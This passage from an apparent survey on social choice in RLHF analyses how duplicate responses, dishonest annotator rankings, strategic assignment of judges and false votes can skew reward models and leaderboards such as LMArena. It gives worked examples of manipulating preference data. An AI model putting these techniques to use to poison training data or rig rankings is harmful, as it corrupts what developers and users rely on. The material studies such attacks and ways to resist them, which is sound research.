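Adding more clones increases the effect. With two refusals directly below B in every ranking, B's share of wins rises from 70 to 80 percent, and with three it reaches 85 percent, while A's stays at 60. Adding a weaker copy of A to the original three responses would help A in the same way. If every annotator ranked the copy directly below A, A would beat B by 11 Borda points to 9. The winner can therefore depend on which response has a slightly worse copy in the slate, whether the copy is there by chance or someone added it to change the result.

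Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each with many near-duplicate versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions partly reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses, but it can affect a Bradley–Terry reward model as if it were evidence about what people prefer.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether the reversal also occurs in actual training. They replaced jokes A, B and C with the colors blue, red and green, and asked a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to name a favorite color. They built two sets of 2,048 artificial comparisons, one with only blue and red and the other with green as well. After standard RLHF, the model almost always answered blue when trained on the first set and red when trained on the second. When trained with a method based on maximal lotteries,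 it gave blue nearly all the probability in both cases.

The experiment confirms that the Borda reversal persists in the model trained with reinforcement learning. But it is an easy case, with one prompt, three one-word answers and comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. It does not show how often responses to real prompts produce the same pattern.

### How copies split the vote

Some researchers have annotators pick only the best response in a slate, as Ziegler and colleagues did with slates of four. Near-duplicate responses then lower each other's vote counts, because people who like one kind of response divide their votes among its versions.

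In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an example in which half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. If people choose between the words "dog" and "cat", each word gets half the votes. If "feline" is then added and the people who prefer cats are indifferent between "cat" and "feline", "dog" should keep its half while the other two get a quarter each. A model that satisfies Luce's condition cannot fit both results. If it gives all three words equal rewards, it fits the first vote but predicts that "dog" will get only a third of the second.

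Near-duplicates also distort the rewards that training fits to observed choices. Xu and colleagues consider a slate with two responses of a kind that 60 percent of people prefer and one of a kind that 40 percent prefer. The two popular responses get 30 percent of the votes each, and the less popular one gets 40 percent. The fitted rewards must reproduce these shares, so the less popular response gets a reward higher than either of the others by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. With one response of each kind, the popular one's reward would have been higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

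The same population gives a different result when annotators rank all three responses. Assume that they order responses of the same kind at random.

| Data | Model | Reward of popular kind minus the other |
|---|---|---|
| One response of each kind | Either | 0.41 |
| Two popular and one other, best only | Plackett–Luce | −0.29 |
| Two popular and one other, full rankings | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |
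| Two popular and one other, full rankings split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |

The extra copy hurts the popular kind of response when annotators name only their favorite. It helps when Plackett–Luce is fitted to full rankings, because 60 percent of annotators now rank two responses above the less popular one, and the model counts this as two defeats. Bradley–Terry gives the right gap here because annotators are evenly split between the two copies, so neither gains from the other. In the joke example, by contrast, everyone prefers B to its clone.

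Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a slate into several pairwise comparisons, though they warn that this may also have flaws. In their three-response example, the conversion doesn't help. Comparing the chosen response with each of the others gives the less popular response four wins for every three losses against each popular one, so its lead is again ln(4/3). A person who picks one popular response also prefers the other popular response to the less popular one, but the conversion omits that preference. Recovering it requires fuller rankings or separate comparisons of pairs.

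#### When the majority's choice loses

The proof of this result implies that, when the data contain two kinds of response, the fitted reward favors the kind whose share of the votes exceeds its share of the responses, counting only slates that contain both kinds. In the example, the popular kind gets 60 percent of the votes but makes up 67 percent of the slate, so the other kind gets the higher reward. In a pair with one response of each kind, each makes up half, so the kind that most voters choose gets the higher reward.

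As a result, a starting model that already writes what most people like can make the problem worse. If it writes the popular kind of response 80 percent of the time, that kind makes up an average of 66 percent of the responses in mixed slates of four, so it needs more than 66 percent support to get the higher reward. In simulations with this starting model, where 60 percent of people preferred the popular kind, training on pairs produced models that consistently gave the popular kind, while training on larger slates produced models that consistently gave the other kind.

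Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with text from real language models. For the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, instructing it to favor concise answers 30 percent of the time and informative ones 70 percent of the time. The simulated annotators chose GPT-4's answers about 70 percent of the time, whatever the size of the slate.

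They then trained reward models on 800 slates, using either one answer each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer about 70 percent of the time. The one trained on slates of four was right less than 50 percent of the time, worse than guessing, because it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

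The rule about shares predicts this reversal, since GPT-4 wrote 75 percent of the answers in each larger slate but received only about 70 percent of the votes. With support above 75 percent, the reward would have favored GPT-4. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but its slate composition was likely to trigger it. The results come from a single prompt, though other prompts reportedly gave similar results, and from simulated annotators whose instructions divided them into two groups. Human annotators might care more about the differences between GPT-4's three answers. The warning applies mainly to slates where annotators choose one favorite, and Xu and colleagues note that the flaw is less pronounced with the usual pairwise data.

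#### Many ways to say the same thing

Some training methods are sensitive to near-duplicates even with pairwise data, because they use the language model's own probabilities as the weights in a choice model, without dividing by the starting model's probabilities. If 60 percent of people prefer one idea to another, these methods train the model to make each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. With 10 wordings of each idea, the model would express the preferred one 60 percent of the time. If the other idea had 100 wordings instead, the total odds would be 10 × 1.5 to 100, and the model would express the preferred idea only 13 percent of the time.

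Xu and colleagues infer that these methods would favor long answers, since a long answer has more near-equivalent wordings. Ordinary RLHF is less prone to this bias because training multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. If every wording of an idea gets the same reward, the number of wordings matters only through how often the starting model expressed that idea. This protection fails if near-duplicates have already distorted the rewards.

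### Giving less weight to crowded responses

Developers can find exact copies of a response and merge their data. Near-copies are harder to handle because any similarity cutoff treats two almost identical cases differently when they fall on either side of it. Procaccia and colleagues instead change the Bradley–Terry fit so that adding a near-copy has little effect.

They first show that the standard fit can fail even when the copy is exact. In their example, three groups have conflicting tastes, and responses A, B and C are separate from the jokes. Each response's score is the sum of its win probabilities, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

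| Response | Score with A, B and C | Score with a second C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B beats C 64 percent of the time and A beats C only 45 percent of the time, so adding a second copy of C adds more to B's score than to A's and moves B into first place. The standard fit ranks the responses in the same order as these scores, so its rewards also change.

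#### How the weights work

The method represents each response as a point in space, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. A response's weight is the share of a chosen space closer to it than to any other response in the data. The method then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the fit by the weights of both responses.

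Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a unit square. Three responses lie at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes these weights.

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

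The two neighbors now have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original response had alone, and the other weights hardly change. The neighbors split this weight very unevenly, but that matters little if people feel nearly the same way about both.

The weighted fit ranks responses by their average share of wins, with each rival counted in proportion to its weight. The previous section described the same kind of average for responses drawn from a pool, but here the weights come from the developer's map of possible responses instead of how often the language model wrote each one. If the responses are spread evenly over the space, the weighted and ordinary fits agree.

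The guarantee is that for any existing set of responses and any tolerance, however small, there is a distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than the tolerance. The new response's reward also differs from that of its neighbor by no more than the tolerance. The proof assumes that the data give the true preference shares for every pair, and that each annotator's reward changes smoothly, so that responses close to each other always have similar rewards.

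These assumptions exclude the joke example, where B and C are neighbors in every ranking but all five annotators prefer B. If the similarity measure nevertheless treated them as close, giving A half the weight and B and C a quarter each, B would still come first, with a weighted share of 0.575 against 0.55 for A. If annotators were evenly split between B and C, B's share would be only 0.45. The weights protect against copies that people find nearly equal, but a response that everyone considers worse can still raise its neighbor's share.

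#### A test on descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on one request, "Describe Paris", with GPT-4o mini writing the descriptions and simulating three types of annotators.

| Share of annotators | Likes most | Mildly interested in | Not interested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Two datasets each had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions. The descriptions in the first focused on food, art or romance. The second added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of those about food. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The weighted fit gave romance the highest average reward on both, and the average reward for each of the original three topics stayed about the same from one dataset to the other.

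The reversal occurs because more descriptions of food help art and hurt romance. If annotators always followed their stated interests, art would beat food 70–30, while romance would lose to food 40–60.

The test used a prompt and a population for which copies affect the result. Procaccia and colleagues point out that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably not fall into such distinct topics, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. They also note that their theory needs many comparisons of every pair, whereas each description in the test appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first so that each group has more comparisons, but grouping again requires a judgment about similarity.

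The choice of space also matters. In the main test it was a cube with one dimension for each of the 1,500 numbers that represented a description, and much of that cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. A second space, which kept every number within a factor of two of one in the data, also ranked romance first. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding, distance and space. The developer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide which responses count as close. A measure that groups texts by topic could treat a correct answer and a subtly wrong one as near-copies.

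### What a middle place reveals about intensity

Maskin argues that Borda's sensitivity to a third option is often desirable, and that Arrow's independence condition is stricter than its purpose requires. The condition is usually meant to prevent vote splitting, which Maskin illustrates with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
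| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |

Under plurality, Trump wins with 40 percent of first places, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place without changing their order of Kasich and Trump, Kasich would win, so plurality violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

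Maskin's weaker condition requires the aggregate order of A and B to be the same in two profiles only if every annotator orders them the same way in both, as in Arrow's version, and also places the same number of other responses between them. In the primary example, Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump, so the weaker condition still rules out plurality. Changing a ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C changes the number of responses between A and B, so the condition allows Borda's rule to reverse their order.

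Maskin's example of such a reversal has the same structure as the jokes, with 55 percent of voters in place of the three annotators and 45 percent in place of the two. No voter ranks the third candidate first, so it splits no votes. Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate that changes the result by moving from last place to first in some rankings. C is not a spoiler by this definition, but it is a clone by Tideman's. The weaker condition therefore prevents spoilers in Maskin's sense without making a method independent of clones.

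#### Inferring the size of a preference

The argument about intensity assumes that an annotator gives the three responses different utilities. An observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the responses in advance considers every assignment of those utilities equally likely. If C ranks between A and B, then A and B have the highest and lowest utilities. If C ranks above or below both, A and B have neighboring utilities, which are closer together. The preference between A and B is therefore stronger on average when C ranks between them.

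For the jokes, suppose each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The expected utilities for first, second and third place are then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The three annotators who prefer A each gain an expected 0.25 if A wins instead of B, for a total of 0.75. The two who prefer B each gain an expected 0.5 if B wins instead, for a total of 1. B therefore has the higher expected total utility, and Borda's rule also picks B.

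That conclusion depends on the distribution. If utilities have an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the expected gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third. A and B then have equal expected totals. If the gap at the top were even larger, A would have the higher expected total. Maskin acknowledges that the observer can infer only that a preference between two options is larger when another option lies between them. Without knowing the distribution, the observer cannot tell whether the gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and third.

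The weaker condition counts only the responses between the two being compared, so it treats the step from first to second place the same as the step from second to third. Under a scoring vector (1, s, 0), the ranking A, B, C gives A a lead of 1 − s over B, while C, A, B gives A a lead of s. A is directly above B in both rankings, so the condition requires the leads to be equal. This means s must be 1/2, which makes Borda's the only scoring rule for three responses that satisfies the condition.

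#### Why the axioms lead to Borda

Maskin proves a more general result, which does not assume a scoring rule. A method that meets the weaker independence condition and the following requirements must be Borda's rule:

- It works for every profile and treats annotators alike and responses alike.
- If a response rises in some annotators' rankings relative to a rival, it does not fall relative to that rival in the collective order, and it moves ahead if the two were tied.
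- If several groups separately produce the same collective ranking without ties, the response at its top also comes first when the groups merge.
- Small changes in the shares of annotators with each ranking do not cause a jump from one strict order to its reverse without passing through a tie.

Nearly all standard rules meet these other requirements, so the weaker independence condition separates Borda's rule from the other standard rules. The requirement about merged groups is much weaker than reinforcement, which already restricts the choice to scoring rules.

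For the jokes, the proof takes three steps.

1. Start with equal thirds of annotators who rank A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. If A ranked above B, symmetry would also put B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The same argument excludes B above A, so the two must tie.
2. Change every C, A, B to A, B, C. A stays directly above B in those rankings, so the weaker condition keeps A and B tied. Two-thirds of annotators now rank A, B, C and one-third rank B, C, A.
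3. Change some of the A, B, C rankings to B, C, A, until the shares are 60 and 40 percent. This raises B relative to A and breaks the tie in B's favor.

Under Borda's rule, one annotator who ranks B two places above A cancels two who rank A one place above B, so A needs the support of more than two-thirds of the annotators to finish above B. Maskin notes that none of the axioms includes such a comparison between people, and that it emerges only when the axioms are combined.

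The proof assumes a continuous population of voters, so that exact ties can occur. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the characterization to finite numbers of voters by adding an axiom that limits sensitivity to small changes in preferences. The condition on merged groups is also necessary, because Maskin describes a rule by Gendler that meets every requirement except this one. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies rules other than Borda's that satisfy Maskin's independence condition.

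A different weakening of Arrow's condition leads to a different winner. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combine their version with five widely accepted axioms and arrive at Split Cycle, a method that follows majority contests but ignores the narrowest win in each cycle. The majority preferences among the jokes contain no cycle, so A defeats both B and C. Maskin's theorem therefore supports Borda's rule only for those who accept that the number of responses ranked between A and B should count.

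#### Near-copies and the intensity argument

Near-copies weaken the inference about intensity because the observer can see that the responses are not interchangeable. Suppose C is the mild joke, B, with one clumsy word added. Anyone whose preference for B over the biting joke, A, outweighs their dislike of that word will rank B, C, A, so C's middle place is almost no evidence of how strong the preference is. If C is a polite refusal, as in the original example, the same ranking shows that the annotator would rather have no joke than the biting one.

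Maskin anticipates part of this objection. A society usually chooses its voting rule before it knows the candidates, so it has no reason to treat them differently. The inference is then right on average across future elections. But an RLHF developer can inspect the responses after sampling them and can often tell a near-copy from a separate option. The five rankings are the same whether C is a near-copy or a separate option, so a method that uses only rankings must count C as evidence about intensity in both cases or in neither.

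## Strategic and dishonest rankings

The three annotators who rank the responses A, B, C want the biting joke, A, to win, but under Borda's rule the mild joke, B, leads by 7 points to 6. If one of them reports A, C, B instead, B loses a point and ties with A at 6. This report is false only about the order of B and C. Voting theorists call this tactic burying, which means ranking a strong rival below a response that the annotator likes less. If a second of the three does the same, A wins with 6 points to 5 for B and 4 for C.

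| Method | Honest rankings | One buries B | Two bury B | Three bury B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A | A | A |
| Mallows | A | A | A | A |
| Borda and Bradley–Terry | B | A and B tie | A | A |
| Plackett–Luce | B | B | A | A and C tie |
| Veto | B | B | C | C |

Bradley–Terry gives the same order as Borda here because every pair has the same number of comparisons. Its reward for A minus its reward for B is −0.31 before any false rankings, 0 after one, and 0.27 after two. With a β of 10 and equal starting probabilities, two false rankings change a model's odds from about 21 to 1 in favor of B to about 15 to 1 in favor of A.

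Plackett–Luce still puts B first after one false ranking because it treats a last place as strong evidence against a response, and A has two last places to B's one. A second false ranking puts A first, because A and B then have two last places each and A has more first places. If all three annotators bury B, then C, the polite refusal, is second in every ranking and ties with A, although everyone actually prefers B to C.

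Burying backfires sooner under veto. Two false rankings leave C with the fewest last places, so C wins, even though it is the last choice of the annotators who buried B. Burying can also backfire under Borda's rule if B's supporters respond. If all three A supporters bury B, the two B supporters can switch to C, B, A, and C then beats A by 7 points to 6.

### How exposed each scoring rule is

With the scoring vector (1, s, 0), raising s makes one kind of dishonest ranking more useful and another less useful. An annotator who honestly prefers A, then B, then C can bury B by ranking it last, which raises A's lead over B from 1 − s to 1, a gain of s. An annotator who honestly prefers C, then A, then B can compromise by ranking A first, giving up on a favorite to help a response with a better chance. This raises A's lead over B from s to 1, a gain of 1 − s.

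| Rule | Gain from burying | Gain from compromising |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Borda | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Veto | 1 | 0 |

The two gains always add up to 1. Plurality removes any reason to bury a rival but strongly rewards compromising. In the primary election example from the previous section, Rubio's supporters could elect Kasich under plurality by ranking him first.

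A dishonest annotator can have more influence when the slate is longer. Under Borda's rule, an annotator who honestly ranks A directly above B gives A a one-point lead. Ranking A first and B last in a slate of m items gives A a lead of m − 1 points, so with nine items, one dishonest annotator can count as much as eight honest ones. Under reciprocal rank with nine items, an annotator can increase A's lead by a factor of only about 1.8 if A and B are their honest top two, but by a factor of 64 if they honestly rank them eighth and ninth. Borda's rule has the lowest worst-case factor of any scoring rule because equal steps make the smallest step as large as possible, but it is still easy to exploit by burying.

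Elections provide some evidence about burying. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites political scientists who studied two Pacific island states. Kiribati uses Borda's rule for some elections, and researchers have documented effective strategic voting there. Nauru uses reciprocal-rank points, and the same strategies seem far less effective there. The two countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

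A single dishonest ranking is more likely to matter when the totals are close. Suppose 50 annotators rank three responses at random. The gap between any two Borda totals has a standard deviation of 10 points, and one annotator can move it by only one point in the direction they prefer. The top two responses will be tied or one point apart in roughly 18 percent of such cases. With 5,000 annotators, the figure falls to about 2 percent. Random rankings tend to produce close results, so a single dishonest ranking matters even less when people clearly favor one response. A coordinated group can have a larger effect, which grows with its size.

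### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one annotator's first choice always wins, if it accepts every profile, picks one winner without using chance, and can elect at least three different responses.

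The theorem guarantees that someone can gain by lying in some profile, but such profiles may be rare or hard to recognize. Under the Mallows model, for instance, nobody can gain in the joke example, but annotators can in other profiles. Suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, four rank B, A, C, and three rank C, A, B. A beats both rivals and wins. If the four who prefer B bury A by reporting B, C, A, they create a majority cycle. The central ranking then overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's 5–4 win over B, and becomes B, C, A.

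Annotators who compare two responses at a time can still gain from answering dishonestly when their answers go into one reward model. Majority rule between two options is strategyproof if the vote decides only that contest. In a Bradley–Terry fit, however, an answer about B and C also affects whether A finishes above B. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C can help A by falsely ranking C above B, while answering the other two comparisons honestly.

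#### When the outcome is a probability

Training on a learned reward gives every response a probability, so an annotator has to weigh changes in all the probabilities, not just a change of winner. Suppose an annotator who supports A values A at 1, B at u and C at 0, and training uses average Borda points as rewards, starting from equal probabilities.

| β | Rankings | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
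|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.168 |
| 1 | One buries B | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.215 |
| 10 | Honest | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| 10 | One buries B | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

At a β of 1, most of the probability that B loses goes to C. Burying B then helps the annotator only if u is below about 0.28, meaning that they find the mild joke only slightly better than a refusal. At a β of 10, almost all of the lost probability goes to A, and burying B helps for any u below about 0.997. Strong training therefore makes burying much more attractive.

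If the model instead gave each response with probability proportional to its Borda points, burying would never help an annotator. The honest rankings give A, B and C probabilities of 6/15, 7/15 and 2/15. One false ranking moves 1/15 from B to C and leaves A unchanged, which only hurts an annotator who prefers B to C. In general, each annotator's points add directly to the probabilities, so annotators do best by giving the most points to the response they like most. The drawback is that the model refuses 13 percent of the time, although everyone prefers the mild joke to a refusal.

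That rule is equivalent to choosing an annotator at random, then selecting their first choice with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3. Gibbard later proved that every strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single annotator or choose between two fixed responses.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses between two options in each situation. They show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when, for each annotator, the other annotators' reports determine a menu of possible outcomes and the rule selects that annotator's favorite from it. Borda's rule fails this condition in the joke example. When the other four annotators report honestly, an A supporter's menu includes a tie between A and B, but ranking honestly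 results in B.

One strategyproof method in their framework is to hold a separate vote on each query. A lie about B and C then affects only the choice between B and C, where it hurts the person who tells it. Another is random dictatorship, which follows one annotator chosen at random. They also prove that a single trained model can have the same expected effect on everyone as random dictatorship. Ordinary pooled RLHF produces such a model if annotators never make mistakes and each has the same weight on every query. When their choices are noisy, annotators can manipulate pooled RLHF. The guarantees assume that everyone's preferences are linear in the same known features and that the developer knows which queries the model will face.

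### How far one annotator can move the reward

A positional scoring rule puts a fixed limit on each annotator's influence on a slate. If the reward is the average of n annotators' points, changing one ranking moves a response's reward by at most the range of the scoring vector divided by n. The gap between two responses can change by at most twice that much, which happens when the annotator moves one response from first to last and the other from last to first. With five annotators and Borda points of 2, 1, 0, one annotator can change a reward by at most 0.4 and a gap by at most 0.8.

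In a likelihood fit, an annotator's influence grows with the number of comparisons they submit. Since log σ(−x) = log σ(x) − x, reversing a label that says i beats j subtracts r_i − r_j from the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. Each further reversal subtracts another such term, and the formula does not limit the total for one person. If developers penalize large rewards by subtracting λ/2 times the sum of their squares, reversing k labels moves the reward vector a distance of at most √2 × k/λ. Without a penalty, a single label can determine whether a reward has a finite estimate.

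If two equally good responses are compared N times, reversing k labels creates a reward gap of about 4k/N. For example, if annotators have split 50–50 over 100 comparisons, reversing ten labels makes the split 60–40 and the gap 0.41. At a β of 10, this gap makes one response about 58 times as likely as the other. Developers can limit this influence by giving each annotator's comparisons a fixed total weight, but this uses less of the information from honest annotators who do more work.

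Most slates in RLHF get only one ranking, so the annotator has no competing rankings to offset and no reason to lie if the ranking affects only that slate. However, a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others. An annotator who wants all responses to be more cautious, for example, might exaggerate that preference on many slates to offset other annotators' labels on other slates.

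### What an annotator must know to gain

To bury a rival successfully, an annotator has to know which response threatens their favorite. Suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, two rank C, B, A and one ranks B, C, A. Borda's rule gives B 6 points, C 5 and A 4. If one of A's supporters thinks B is the only serious rival and reports A, C, B, then C, the response that annotator likes least, wins by 6 points to 5.

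Annotators who see only their own slate usually don't know how others have ranked it, and they may not know how the developer will combine the rankings. Those who know both can easily find a dishonest ranking that helps their favorite. Under Borda's rule, an annotator can put the favorite first and list the others in reverse order of their current totals, so that the strongest rival gets the fewest points. If this ranking doesn't make the favorite win, no other ranking will.

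Two annotators working together face a harder problem, because they must divide points among the rivals so that none overtakes the favorite. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proved that finding such a pair of rankings is NP-hard. Researchers had already shown in 2007 that manipulation is NP-hard when votes have different weights. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) found that even with only two honest voters, finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard if one of them has a fixed weight above 1, but there is an efficient algorithm for weights up to 1.

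These results offer little protection in practice. Davies and colleagues' approximate methods, based on ideas from packing and scheduling, found optimal manipulations in almost all the random elections they tested. RLHF slates are also short enough to search completely. With six responses, two annotators have only 518,400 possible combinations of rankings.

### Learning from annotators who may lie

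*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models annotators who care about the behavior of the trained model. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. The developer gives each annotator a fixed set of pairs. An honest annotator answers according to a Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while a dishonest one chooses other weights and answers according to the same model. The developer wants to maximize the annotators' average true reward.

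In one of their examples, the two features can be read as wit and courtesy. The first annotator cares only about wit and the second only about courtesy. One response scores 1/2 on both, while another scores 3/4 on wit and 0 on courtesy. With honest answers, the balanced response has the higher total, 1 against 3/4. If the first annotator pretends to dislike courtesy as much as they like wit, the two annotators' weights on courtesy cancel. The witty response then wins, and the first annotator's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4 while the second's falls from 1/2 to 0. A method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off annotator is vulnerable to the same kind of lie.

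In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce average welfare from close to the maximum to almost zero. The annotator pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody and that only their preferred response has. The example depends on the honest annotators' preferences being so weak that their combined weight is no greater than the weight the liar claims. It proves that the damage has no general limit, but one liar among many people with equally strong preferences would have much less power.

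#### The price of complete honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method with k annotators can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Suppose each annotator has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1. The shared choice gives average welfare of nearly 1. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method without randomness must follow one annotator or choose between two fixed responses. Following one annotator gives average welfare of about 1/k, and a fixed pair may not include the shared choice. Randomizing doesn't help, because the shared choice could be any of many responses, and the fixed pairs would rarely select most of them.

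With 40 annotators and rewards that are never negative, random dictatorship always achieves at least 2.5 percent of the optimum, and no strategyproof method has a better worst-case guarantee. The result depends on allowing any combination of preferences, and real annotators usually agree much more than in this example.

#### Using the median

A better guarantee is possible if preferences have more structure. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, explain why the median protects against dishonest reports when each person reports a number and wants the estimate to be close to their true value. If five people have true values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and median are both 3. The person whose value is 4 can raise the mean to 4 by reporting 9, but the median stays at 3.

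Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to reward weights:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's answers.
2. Draw a region around each set of estimated weights that probably contains the weights the annotator used.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights from these regions.
4. Choose the model behavior whose worst reward over all these medians is highest.

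The method requires that training can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This is a strong requirement, because more detailed responses are usually longer and a slate of three jokes doesn't contain every combination of features. With an odd number of annotators, the median weight on courtesy is positive only if most of them want more courtesy, so taking the median amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, an annotator's best strategy would always be to report honestly.

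In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of answers, and estimation errors can make lying worthwhile. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and κ is larger when an annotator's comparisons cover the possible behaviors poorly. Halving the limit takes about four times as many comparisons. Annotators who exaggerate the strength of their preferences without reversing their direction do no harm to the guarantee on average welfare.

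The bound on lost welfare has two parts. With k annotators who each make n comparisons, the first part shrinks as 1/√k and the second grows as k/√n. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

The first part also assumes that the median is close to the mean, which is not true for every population. If 60 percent of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 4, the mean is 1 and the median is −1. Adding more annotators would not close this gap, so the method would settle on the behavior with lower average welfare. Using the median discourages lying because extreme reports have little effect on it, but this also means that sincere strong preferences have little effect.

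Kim and colleagues offer a different partial guarantee for a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their size. They assume that each group cares only about the probability of its favorite response. A group then always does best by naming its true favorite, and it can gain only a limited amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

Developers could also test a method by searching for dishonest rankings that benefit the people who submit them, but a weak search would give false reassurance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this problem in auctions designed by neural networks. Some auctions appeared to reward honest bidding during training, but researchers found profitable false bids when they searched harder.

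### Steering a model with honest judgments

Someone who controls which annotators judge which responses can influence a model even if every annotator is honest. In the joke example, suppose only three of the five annotators compare A with B. A wins 3–0 if they are the three A supporters, and loses 2–1 if they are one A supporter and both B supporters.

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tests whether this works when the organization fixes each person's workload and the number of judgments per item. Someone assigns people to items using their past judgments, but not their judgments of the new items. The assigner can exploit people who are stricter about some topics than others. People who are harsh about everything don't help, because they contribute the same number of judgments under any assignment.

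The experiments used recorded judgments, so all the feedback was real. In one dataset, 104 people had judged the safety of 350 chatbot exchanges. Liu and colleagues assigned each person three items and each item three judges, then trained a small language model on the results. Strategic assignment raised the share of new responses that the model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one split of the data, but only 5 points in another, compared with assignments that ignored past judgments. Two tests on a larger dataset found increases of 9 and 6 points, but the 6-point result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. An earlier comparison for that test, using different reference assignments, had found a decrease of about 6 points, so ordinary variation in who judges what can change the result as much as strategic assignment does.

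A second dataset, with ratings of hazards in videos, gave steadier results. Strategic assignment raised the model's average rating by 3.6 points or lowered it by 3.5 on a 100-point scale. This raised the share of videos flagged as highly hazardous by 12 percentage points or lowered it by 9. When Liu and colleagues swapped people's histories before choosing assignments, the resulting models were not steered in the same way, so unusual assignments alone do not explain the effect.

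Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignores judgments, reduced the gap between the upward- and downward-steered models on the video task. Quotas for the mix of content each person judges, and later corrections to the model's scores, helped on some tasks but not others. An organization that checks only how much each person contributes will miss this kind of steering, so it also needs records of who judged what.

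### Manipulated leaderboards

Public leaderboards have users compare responses from two anonymous language models, then apply Bradley–Terry to the votes to rank the models. Companies have a commercial reason to want a high rank, and anyone can vote. Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 votes on 55 models from the LMArena leaderboard to test how far a dishonest participant could move a model in the rankings. They ran all their tests on a copy of the data, leaving the live rankings unchanged.

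| Manipulation | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| False votes | 20 places |
| Adding copies of other models | 15 places |
| Choosing prompts that suit the model | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

False votes could raise a model even when they compared two of its rivals, for the same reason that burying B helps A. Added copies work like the clones in the previous section. Choosing favorable prompts can work even if every vote is sincere. The tests of false votes and favorable prompts added at most 10,000 votes, about 10 percent of the total, but less than 2 percent was enough to raise a model two or three places. Models just below a cluster of closely rated rivals were the easiest to move.

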